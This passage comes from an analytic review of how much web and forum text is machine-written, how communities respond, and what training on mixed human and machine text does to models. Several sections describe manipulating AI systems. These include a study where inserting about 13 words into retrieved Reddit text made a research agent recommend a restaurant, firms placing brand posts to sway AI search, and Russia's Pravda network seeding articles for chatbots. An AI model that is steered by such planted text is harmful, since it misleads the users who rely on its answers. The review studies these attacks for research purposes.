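|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled pages in all languages with enough text | A model generated or edited it | Corrects for both kinds | 24%, August 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Crawled English pages | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | None | 10%, July 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | None | 35%, July 2026 |
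| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | A model generated it or assisted | None | 35%, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | Most of the article | Averages three detectors | 50%, early 2026 |
| He and Govindan | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Most of the site | Combines scores from 15 pages | 21%, early 2026 |

It remains unexplained why Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages of any age, 32.8%, is almost as high as the 35% that two other teams found for new pages alone. If 35% of new pages were machine-written and no old ones were, about 94% of the crawled pages would have to date from after ChatGPT's release. Common Crawl gives priority to pages it has never fetched, but so high a proportion still seems unlikely. Perhaps the machine-written share of new pages is now well above 35%, since Dolezal and colleagues' data end in May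 2025 and Pew's cut-off may miss many machine-written pages.

The other puzzle is that Graphite finds a plateau where Visokay and colleagues find faster growth. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took the plateau as a sign that the feared takeover had not happened, or at least not yet. A steady share among new pages would still raise the share in the crawl as old pages disappear. In a simple model,

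yearly increase = (share of pages replaced each year) × (machine-written share of new pages − machine-written share of all pages).

If new pages replace a fifth of the crawl each year and half of them are machine-written, a crawl that starts out 10% machine-written gains 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8 percentage points in the first year. Once it reaches 24%, it gains only about 5 points a year. So if the machine-written share of new pages levels off, the share in the whole crawl should grow more slowly, but Visokay and colleagues find that its growth nearly doubled.

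Articles may have changed earlier than other pages. If shops and local businesses began to use language models for their product and service pages in 2025, the change would appear in the crawl but not in Graphite's sample. People may also be using models to rewrite existing pages. Some of the acceleration could come from the detector, if its false-alarm rate has risen. Scoring a dated sample of all kinds of pages, year by year, would help decide between these explanations.

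### More alike and more cheerful

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about what machine-written text is doing to the web. For each belief, they calculated a relevant measure for every monthly sample and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of machine text the detector found. They also asked 853 people, nearly all in the United States, about the same beliefs. In the table, p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

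| Belief | What the researchers measured | Correlation with machine text | p | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| False statements are more common | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
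| Articles link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| Texts are longer and say less | How far a file shrinks when compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

The published percentages for the answers on false statements add up to 110%, so the 75% may be ten points too high. People who rarely used AI were more likely to hold these beliefs than regular users.

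Only the first two relationships were significant. Correlations over 33 months are weak evidence, because anything that changed steadily in that period would also correlate with the rise in machine text. The direct comparisons between pages are more convincing. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were, and their average positive sentiment score was 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human-written pages.

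Subject matter could still explain part of both differences. If machine-written pages mostly advertise products and services, they will be cheerful and will resemble one another because they cover fewer subjects. The study doesn't compare human and machine-written pages on the same subject. The similarity scores are also very low, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1, so two randomly chosen machine-written pages still have little in common.

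The study found no significant fall in accuracy, but its sample was so small that it could easily have missed a real increase in errors. Fifty paid fact-checkers each examined claims from five web pages, with some overlap, so they checked at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month.

The measure of style, overlap in three-character sequences, was also crude. It depends heavily on spelling and on the subject of a page, and it would barely register a change in tone or rhythm. Pew Research Center looked for particular habits instead, and found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023 and Oxford commas 63% more frequent. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled in frequency, though it was still rare. Some features of style are clearly spreading, even if the overall variety of writing has not measurably fallen.

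### Machine text at the edge, memes from the core

Visokay and colleagues found the least machine-written text on the most central websites. Morina and Bernstein found that central sites started most of the memes that spread in their study. Both teams measured centrality with Common Crawl's link graph. Together, these findings seem to imply that machine-written text is accumulating mainly in places that few people copy.

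However, the two cores contain different sites. The meme study's core included social platforms such as Reddit and Facebook, while Visokay and colleagues' top tier consists largely of hosting platforms and institutions, such as WordPress.org, Wix, the Internet Archive, the European Union and Harvard. Many social platforms block the crawler, so few or none of their pages can be in the sample, however many links they attract. The 11.6% is a reasonable estimate for the crawlable pages of central websites, but not for the communities that start most memes. Visokay and colleagues say that they can't draw any conclusions about social platforms from their results.

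The method is poorly suited to discussions, even those the crawler can read. A page with one short post has too little text to qualify. A long thread qualifies but gets a single label, so a page with 30 human comments and 10 machine-written ones is labeled either entirely human or entirely machine-written. A text detector also misses the words inside a meme, because they are part of the picture. Measuring machine-written text in communities such as Reddit therefore requires the posts themselves.

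The figure for the least central tier is also a poor guide to small forums. A hobby forum with a few hundred members would probably be in the same tier as the dog-walking service, but businesses have reasons to publish machine-written text that hobbyists mostly lack. The tier's average of 27.5% would hardly change whether the forum's true share were 5% or 50%.

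## Machine-written posts inside discussion communities

Researchers can download Reddit posts from public archives, so they can run detectors on individual comments instead of whole web pages. They estimate that a few per cent of Reddit's text is machine-written, well below the 24% that Visokay and colleagues found for crawled pages. The share is much higher in opening posts than in replies. People have almost stopped posting on Stack Overflow, which is a bigger change there than the arrival of machine-written text.

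### Nine million long comments

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected three years of posts, from January 2022 to December 2024, from 51 popular subreddits. They used a detector called Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on the tendency of language models to choose probable words. A small model reads the text and calculates

score = (actual log-probability − expected log-probability) / standard deviation,

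where the first term adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the text, and the second is the total that the small model would expect if it had picked the words itself. Machine-written text usually scores higher than human text.

The researchers deliberately made their count conservative. They counted a text as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more, and they scored only texts of at least 250 tokens (about 170 words), which left 9.0 million of the 38.1 million comments. Lowering the probability threshold to 95% doubled the estimate.

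| Type of community | Share of scored comments | Share of flagged comments | Highest monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3%, askscience, July 2023 |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7%, malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3%, politics, September 2023 |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5%, teenagers, February 2023 |
| Casual chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1%, funny, May 2023 |

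La Cava and colleagues conclude that machine text was most common in technical and support communities, but their figures support this only for the technical ones. Support communities supplied half of the scored comments but only about a quarter of those flagged as machine-written, so their average rate was below the whole sample's. Some, such as GetMotivated, had a steady supply of machine text, while SuicideWatch and mentalhealth had very little.

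The highest peak, on the teenagers subreddit, is doubtful because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. Many of the flagged comments lacked punctuation and repeated themselves. The researchers suspect older text generators, but people who paste the same phrase many times also produce very predictable text. The highest rate for opening posts, 7.5% on the socialism subreddit, is also doubtful because it comes from the last quarter of 2022, and ChatGPT only came out on 30 November. The 2023 peaks on askscience and malefashionadvice are easier to believe.

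The detector may also have missed a lot of machine-written text. Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models reply to real Reddit posts and measured how often Fast-DetectGPT gave a machine-written reply a higher score than a human one. It did so 79% of the time for GPT-4o, but only 55% to 66% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, where guessing would give 50%. Their test included much shorter comments, so the detector probably did better on La Cava and colleagues' long ones.

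At the peak, about 2% of users posted anything that the detector flagged, and flagged text made up 10% to 40% of what those users wrote. La Cava and colleagues take this as a sign that a small group relies heavily on chatbots. But if someone writes five long comments and the detector wrongly flags one, that person's flagged share is 20%, so some of these users may never have used a chatbot.

In all five types of community, flagged comments expressed more admiration and gratitude than human ones and referred less to shared experiences and interests. In the discussion communities, they also contained less conflict. A corpus with more machine-written comments would therefore contain more praise, fewer mentions of shared experiences, and probably less arguing.

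Readers did not seem to mind machine-written comments. Votes on flagged and unflagged comments differed consistently in 26 of 102 combinations of subreddit and month, and the flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those 26. When votes on opening posts differed, the flagged posts more often scored lower. The comparisons did not adjust for subject or the author's popularity, so they don't show that machine writing itself caused the differences.

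### What readers saw in 2026

Pangram, which makes a detector for machine-written text, has a browser extension that scores posts as people scroll past them. PPC Land reports the extension's results for about a million posts of at least 50 words, which users agreed to share in the spring and summer of 2026. On Reddit, Pangram classed 4.4% of the posts as machine-written, the lowest share of the five platforms it covered. It classed 98.1% of replies as human-written, but 11.6% of opening posts as machine-written. The difference was still about fivefold when Pangram compared replies and opening posts of similar length.

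The share on X was 10%. Models had written 24% of X's long articles entirely and another 23% in part. On LinkedIn, more than 40% of posts over 250 words were entirely machine-written.

The sample consists of what people with an AI detector in their browser read. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that the true shares are higher because such people avoid machine text. They might equally work in technology or marketing, where feeds contain more of it, in which case the true shares would be lower. The sample also misses posts that hardly anyone reads, which a crawler would collect.

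The split between opening posts and replies matters because the opening post sets the subject. If a program writes a question and forty people answer it, people wrote nearly all of the thread, but its subject came from the program.

The evidence for other communities is weaker. La Cava and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles may be machine-written. Neither La Cava and colleagues nor Pangram covers independent specialist forums or 4chan, and many 4chan posts would be too short for their detectors. Han and colleagues treat the remaining Stack Overflow posts as human because the site bans machine-written ones, although they acknowledge that enforcement is imperfect.

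### Who posts it

Some machine-written comments come from people who build up accounts to sell or to use for spam. An account with months of ordinary-looking comments attracts less suspicion than a new one, and a language model can write those comments for almost nothing. Even before ChatGPT, one Reddit moderator interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) had been finding copied comments, and comments from simple statistical text generators, on accounts with suspicious ages and histories.

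Marketers have a newer motive to post on Reddit, because chatbots often cite it when they recommend products. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes RedRover, a company that offers to place brands on Reddit to change AI search results. Siege Media, a marketing firm, examined 802 Reddit posts that AI search tools had cited and told brands that "the communities worth targeting are still out there".

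Such advertising can be hard to recognise. On the biohackers subreddit, someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After people replied, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. A moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. The subreddit eventually banned all discussion of peptides, even by members who had nothing to sell.

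Many other people use a chatbot to improve something they meant to say anyway. LinkedIn long had a writing assistant built into its post button, and Pangram found that people use AI more when they post professionally under their own names than on anonymous sites. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors and found that, among posts by the same person, those with more AI writing got more engagement. This may be because people put more effort into posts that matter to them, but an author who sees the higher engagement still has a reason to keep using AI. A polished post may describe the author's own experience in the model's tone, and a detector score cannot show which parts came from the author.

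### Live search is not training

The marketers are mostly trying to influence live search. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. That text can affect the answer but doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas training text can only affect later models.

In the study that 404 Media reported, Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University tested live search by "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. The agents cited user-generated sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia for about half of all queries. When the researchers edited a comment about food in Austin to add one sentence recommending a Mexican restaurant, the agent recommended the restaurant too. As few as 13 words were often enough, especially if they resembled the user's question.

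The researchers altered the text after the agent's software had retrieved it, so they posted nothing on Reddit and no real readers saw the changes. But a real advertiser would have to get past the moderators and appear in the search results, and the experiment skipped both steps.

Those 13 words would have far less effect in training. They would first have to get through crawling and filtering, and would then make up about one part in a trillion of a corpus as large as K2-Horizon's. A campaign that posts thousands of versions is a more serious possibility, and experiments with planted training documents can test it. If a moderator removes a comment, search engines will eventually stop returning it, but copies will remain in older crawls.

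### Pravda

Russia's Pravda network is the best-known attempt to fill the web with text for language models, though it publishes on its own websites instead of in forums. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024 as a group of more than 190 sites in several languages. The network published 3.6 million articles that year, according to Meduza (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI systems more than human readers, a tactic researchers now call LLM grooming.

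In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots with false claims from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate a month later. The researchers asked each of four chatbots 13 questions, in four separate sessions from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site included some warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

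All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions about claims that the mainstream press had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, chose obscure ones, and counted answers that mentioned a claim to debunk it.

The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. A propagandist can create a data void by inventing a scandal that no newspaper has covered and publishing fifty articles about it. Riddle also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. The 5% depends partly on the choice of questions, since three of the 13 were about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked.

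Later audits differ in the same way. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) selected topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian front organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). But Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, tested chatbots on a larger scale with an automated system, and report that the leading ones repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier audits suggested, particularly in answer to general questions about Ukraine. Chatbots seem to repeat false claims much more often on obscure topics than on the questions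 most people ask.

These audits provide little evidence about training. The chatbots in the April 2025 study could search the web, so a link to a Pravda article shows only that the search found it. To test whether the network's articles affect models through training, researchers would have to switch search off, or compare models trained with and without the articles. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual European model, removed Pravda's sites from their training data without waiting for such a test (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

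Russian operators evidently think the effort is worthwhile. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The documents include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and a Wikipedia-like site for Armenia. At least three imitation encyclopedias went online before the hosting provider blocked them. Contractors have a reason to exaggerate what they can achieve, so the documents are better evidence of intentions than of results.

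### The emptying of Stack Overflow

People asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. PPC Land gives yearly totals from the site's public database of 1.34 million in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the actual earlier totals were probably higher.

Some of the decline has other causes. The yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later policy changes make it impossible to attribute the whole decline after 2022 to AI.

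To isolate ChatGPT's effect, researchers compare Stack Overflow with communities that ChatGPT should have affected less. If posts fell from 100 to 70 a week on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a 22% fall (0.70/0.90 − 1). This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without ChatGPT.

In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites. Ibrahim and Zaki present the result alongside work by Xue and colleagues, Gao and Hahn, Burtch and colleagues, and Koonchanok.

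| Study | Communities | Comparison | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Other websites | −15.6% in the first version, −25% in the published one |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | −14% on average |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No fall |
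| Koonchanok | One test-preparation community | None | No fall |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5.1%, not significant |

Ibrahim and Zaki checked their method by repeating it for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect was zero. For the advice communities, the false effects ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise. Posts in subreddits for casual curiosity, such as explainlikeimfive, had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years when ChatGPT launched, so their 18% fall relative to the hobby communities after the launch is not strong evidence of displacement.

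The two researchers argue that such drift could explain every published estimate. Their argument is persuasive for the 8.3% fall on Reddit but less so for Stack Overflow's 92% fall in three years, because they measured drift between subreddits and found none close to that size. Together, the studies suggest that ChatGPT drew people away from a site for programming questions but not, at least in its first six months, from Reddit's advice forums.

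Han and colleagues found that the easy questions that disappeared were mostly on well-covered topics. Among questions about the Python programming language, the share that were advanced rose from about 15% to 54%. If those shares hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell, from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. Future training data will therefore contain few new Stack Overflow threads of any kind.

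### Bans, labels and human checks

Stack Overflow banned machine-written content soon after ChatGPT's release. Reddit leaves much of the policing to volunteer moderators. The moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed looked for phrases typical of machine-written text, unusual account histories, factual errors and posts that did not sound like their community. Some programmed Reddit's automatic filter to look for these signs, and six pasted suspicious posts into outside detectors, although most knew that such tools were unreliable. *Forget AI slop. We’re entering our generative smog era* (Boran, 2026) reports that the 15 moderators in the study worried about the quality of posts, relations between members and their own ability to govern.

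In March 2026 Reddit announced a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land (2026). It also began to require accounts that behave suspiciously, for instance by posting unusually fast, to prove that a human runs them. CyberInsider reports that Reddit already removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. These measures can catch a program that posts by itself, but not a person who passes the check and then pastes in text from a chatbot.

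LinkedIn has added a button for reporting "AI slop" and says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day, according to Fortune (2026). Pangram's AI-text detector flagged an executive's post announcing that LinkedIn would demote machine-written content.

There is little evidence that any of this works. A count of removed accounts does not show how many remain. Pangram's figures for Reddit are more encouraging. The company credits Reddit's spam policy for the small share of machine-written replies, but the same policy evidently lets many machine-written opening posts through. In Liu's study of Stack Exchange, chatbot vocabulary clearly rose on the sites where members had edited answers least. Active editors may keep machine text out, though sites with active editors also differ from the others in subject and size. A better test would compare similar communities before and after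 only some of them adopted a ban.

Stricter enforcement also harms people whose own writing is mistaken for machine text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts, a small difference that could partly reflect real AI use.

Human judges can become too suspicious as well. Members of the subreddit RealOrAI guess whether pictures and other media are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that the odds that they would call a genuine item AI-made rose by about 16% a month. They got better at recognising AI-made items at a similar pace, apparently because they were calling more items of both kinds fake.

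## What training on mixed human and machine text does to a model

When each language model trains only on text from the model before it, quality falls and rare content disappears. In most experiments, the average error stays limited if developers keep the human text and add machine-written text to it. Some developers now deliberately add trillions of machine-written tokens because the resulting models score better on tests. Much less is known about what happens to ideas that only a few people have written about, including all new ideas.

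### Refitting a curve to its own samples

Model collapse can happen even in models that don't involve language. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to them. The curve is defined by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The researcher then draws 100 artificial heights from the curve, throws away the real ones, fits a new curve to the artificial heights, and repeats the process.

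Heights in a sample lie slightly closer to the sample's own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from. If the researcher computes the variance by averaging over the n heights, it therefore shrinks a little each time:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

With 100 heights per round, the variance is expected to shrink by 1% each round, so about 37% of it (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. With 10,000 heights per round, 99% would be left.

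Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Most curves still narrow, because the random errors multiply. If a variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half, its average doesn't change, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it. A few very wide curves keep the average up while the typical curve narrows. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the variance reaches zero even with the correction, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to n.

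The mean also drifts, because each round moves it by a small random amount and no real heights remain in the data to correct it. The final curve is a narrow spike, probably centered on the wrong height.

### How rare items disappear

Sampling text from a model removes rare items first. Suppose one document in 100,000 mentions a certain idea, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A sample of 100,000 documents from the model will contain no mention of the idea with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. A successor trained only on such a sample cannot learn the idea.

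Common items last much longer than rare ones. Suresh and colleagues show that an item with c occurrences in the original data survives k rounds of sampling with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−c/k). Over ten rounds, this minimum is about 10% for an item that occurs once, 63% for one that occurs 10 times, and more than 99.99% for one that occurs 100 times.

The bound depends on the number of occurrences, whatever the size of the corpus, so an idea that appears in five documents could vanish within a few rounds even from a corpus of a quadrillion tokens. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring result in *Position*, but it concerns total collapse, when only one item is left. They show that the expected number of rounds before total collapse increases with the size of the sample, and conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions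 of models before noticing the onset.

Unlike a list of counts, a real model may fail to learn an idea from a single document, or may reconstruct a lost idea from related ones. The software that generates text also usually favours likely words more strongly than the model's probabilities do, so a rare idea can disappear faster than it would by chance alone. One setting, called temperature, can sharpen those probabilities. At 0.5, a choice between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% becomes roughly 99% to 1%. Another common method, top-p sampling, discards the least likely words altogether. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that text generated by Meta's Llama 2 with such settings had lost some of the rare patterns in the original.

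### Ten generations of church towers

Much of the public alarm about collapse comes from an experiment by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each passage of 64 tokens, the model then generated the next 64. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, and repeated the process for later generations.

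Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled but relevant passage about architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

In the best-known demonstration of collapse, the error on real Wikipedia text rose and then levelled off when the researchers kept none of the original articles. Schaeffer and colleagues put the plateau at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly, so a modest amount of human text prevented most of the damage.

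The models' output became less varied, with more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. The models also made new kinds of error, writing strange passages that the first model would never have produced. The researchers suspected that repetition might be the cause, so they penalised repeated phrases, but this made the results worse.

The researchers probably exaggerated the loss of variety by generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Each generation therefore removed unusual wording by design. But the experiment was also milder than training each new model from scratch would have been, because every generation started from a model that had already learned from a large amount of human text.

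### Keeping the human text

Existing web text remains available after a company trains a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two methods, replacing the training data in each round and accumulating it. When data accumulates, each new model trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models.

They could work out the result exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. In each round, the fitted model labels a new batch of examples, with some random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If the new batch replaces the old data, the noise from each round adds to the last, and the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If all the data stay, then

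error after n rounds = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise moves the fitted model 1/i as much as it would alone. The error is squared, so the batch adds 1/i² to the total, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

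| Round | Replace the data | Machine data only, but growing | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is original, but the error is just 63% higher than at the start. The machine-only dataset grows to the same size, so the benefit doesn't come from volume alone.

The same pattern appeared in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short stories for young children. The error rose with every round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but not of human authorship. The stories are also much less varied than the web and contain few rare ideas to lose.

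Some rare content disappeared even with accumulation. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to have glasses or other accessories.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that keeping the original data and adding machine-generated data limits how far linear regression models drift. *Context Collapse* (2026), a literature survey, overstates how general this proof is when it says that keeping human text and adding machine text provably limits drift. Other researchers have since extended the result. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), theoretical work now shows that mixing in clean data reduces collapse for a broad range of statistical methods, and collapse tends to occur when a model gets too little natural data. Most of those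 methods are far simpler than a large language model.

Developers also filter the accumulated web text and train on a sample of it, so the amount of human text in a corpus can fall even if none disappears from the web. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilise in experiments of this kind, but they knew of no proof that it does.

### Whether 1% of machine text is too much

Another result seems to contradict the reassuring one. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, warn that a corpus with as little as 1% machine-written data can cause collapse, in the sense that more data eventually stops helping. Their main formula, again for linear regression, is approximately

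error = σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of adjustable values in the model, σ² is the amount of random noise, p is the machine-generated share of the data and c² measures how far the machine's answers differ from the true ones. As n grows, the first term falls towards zero, but the second stays the same.

The warning is correct, but the formula implies a smaller effect than the warning suggests. With p = 1%, the floor is 0.01² × c² = 0.0001c², or one ten-thousandth of the error from training on machine data alone. The floor is about 6% of that error at p = 24%, the share that Visokay and colleagues found in the August 2026 crawl, and 25% at p = 50%. If the noise and the mismatch are equally large, a 1% share of machine data becomes the main source of error only when there are more than 10,000 examples for each adjustable value.

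The two results also differ in their assumptions about machine errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume new random noise in each round, which partly averages out. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that machine answers are consistently wrong, so collecting more of them doesn't correct the mistake. Chatbot text probably has both types of error. Giving the machine data less weight reduces the error that more data can't remove, but doesn't eliminate it unless the weight is zero.

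Results from linear regression may overstate the problem for language models, because linear regression has to apply one rule to every example, while a language model can use context. A language model might learn to predict promotional phrases after the opening of a machine-written advertisement and blunt remarks after the opening of a forum argument, so that mistakes about one affect the other less.

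Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories written by another model, Mixtral. When a moderate share of the stories came from another GPT-2 instead, the model improved more slowly as the dataset grew. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but their experiment did not reach that point.

Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. When GPT-2 models of three sizes were trained only on generated stories, the larger ones did better on datasets below about 10 billion tokens and worse on those above 30 billion. The theory predicts such a reversal, but the largest model had only 204 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of where the reversal would occur in current models.

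### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers sometimes disagree about model collapse because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern average error, which might rise slightly, jump or grow without limit. Others concern a loss of variety, in which rare items disappear, distinct groups merge or the whole distribution narrows. Researchers also use the term for invented content and for cases where extra data helps less than before.

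In one experiment with generated pictures of faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers described the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau in the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. More than two years later, the field still had no general definition of collapse, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

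Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely under realistic conditions, since developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. But they expect models to lose some rare content, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and Kazdan are not neutral in this dispute, since Schaeffer is an author of the accumulation study and Kazdan has published further work supporting it. But their prediction about rare content goes against the optimistic reading of that study.

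A model can lose rare ideas while its average error barely changes. Suppose an idea is the right continuation in one of every 100,000 predictions, and a new model gives it a hundredth of the probability that the old model did. The average loss rises by ln(100)/100,000, or about 0.00005. No ordinary test would detect this change, although the model would now hardly ever mention the idea. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no work that connects the accumulation of data with any definition of model collapse other than average error. The proofs that accumulation works therefore do not show that it protects rare ideas.

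### Machine-written text on purpose

While some researchers studied how machine text damages models, others found ways to improve models with it. The most common method is rephrasing, in which a developer gives a web page to a language model and asks for the same information in another form. A rambling forum thread about slugs might become a list of questions and answers, and a page of rainfall figures might become a maths problem with a worked solution.

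In 2025, developers used this method on a very large scale. Nemotron-CC rephrased two trillion tokens, and other teams built the synthetic datasets REWIRE and BeyondWeb. Each team reported an improvement over a baseline it chose, which made the methods hard to compare.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested them under the same conditions. For each experiment, they trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters, usually on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original web text. They averaged its scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. For the rephrased text in the table, a small model, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, rewrote educational pages from a corpus called FineWeb.

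| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb educational pages, unchanged | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best unchanged web corpus they tested | 13.8 |
| Half rephrased in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rephrased as varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rephrased as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rephrased as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Half rephrased as tables | 14.8 |
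| Half rephrased as maths problems | 15.3 |

Models trained on either of the finished 2025 datasets, REWIRE and the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, scored 13.5, slightly below models trained on the good web text in DCLM. But the question-and-answer instructions from Nemotron-CC beat DCLM when the researchers used them alone, as did the researchers' own four formats. Their best result, 17.2, came from tables written by another small model, SmolLM2.

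As Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge, some of this improvement may come from the choice of tests, since a model trained on many maths problems and tables will do well on questions about them. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues, a model trained with rephrased tables scored 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. Wettig and colleagues saw a similar drop in social understanding when they selected educational pages, which, like rephrased tables, favour explanation over ordinary conversation.

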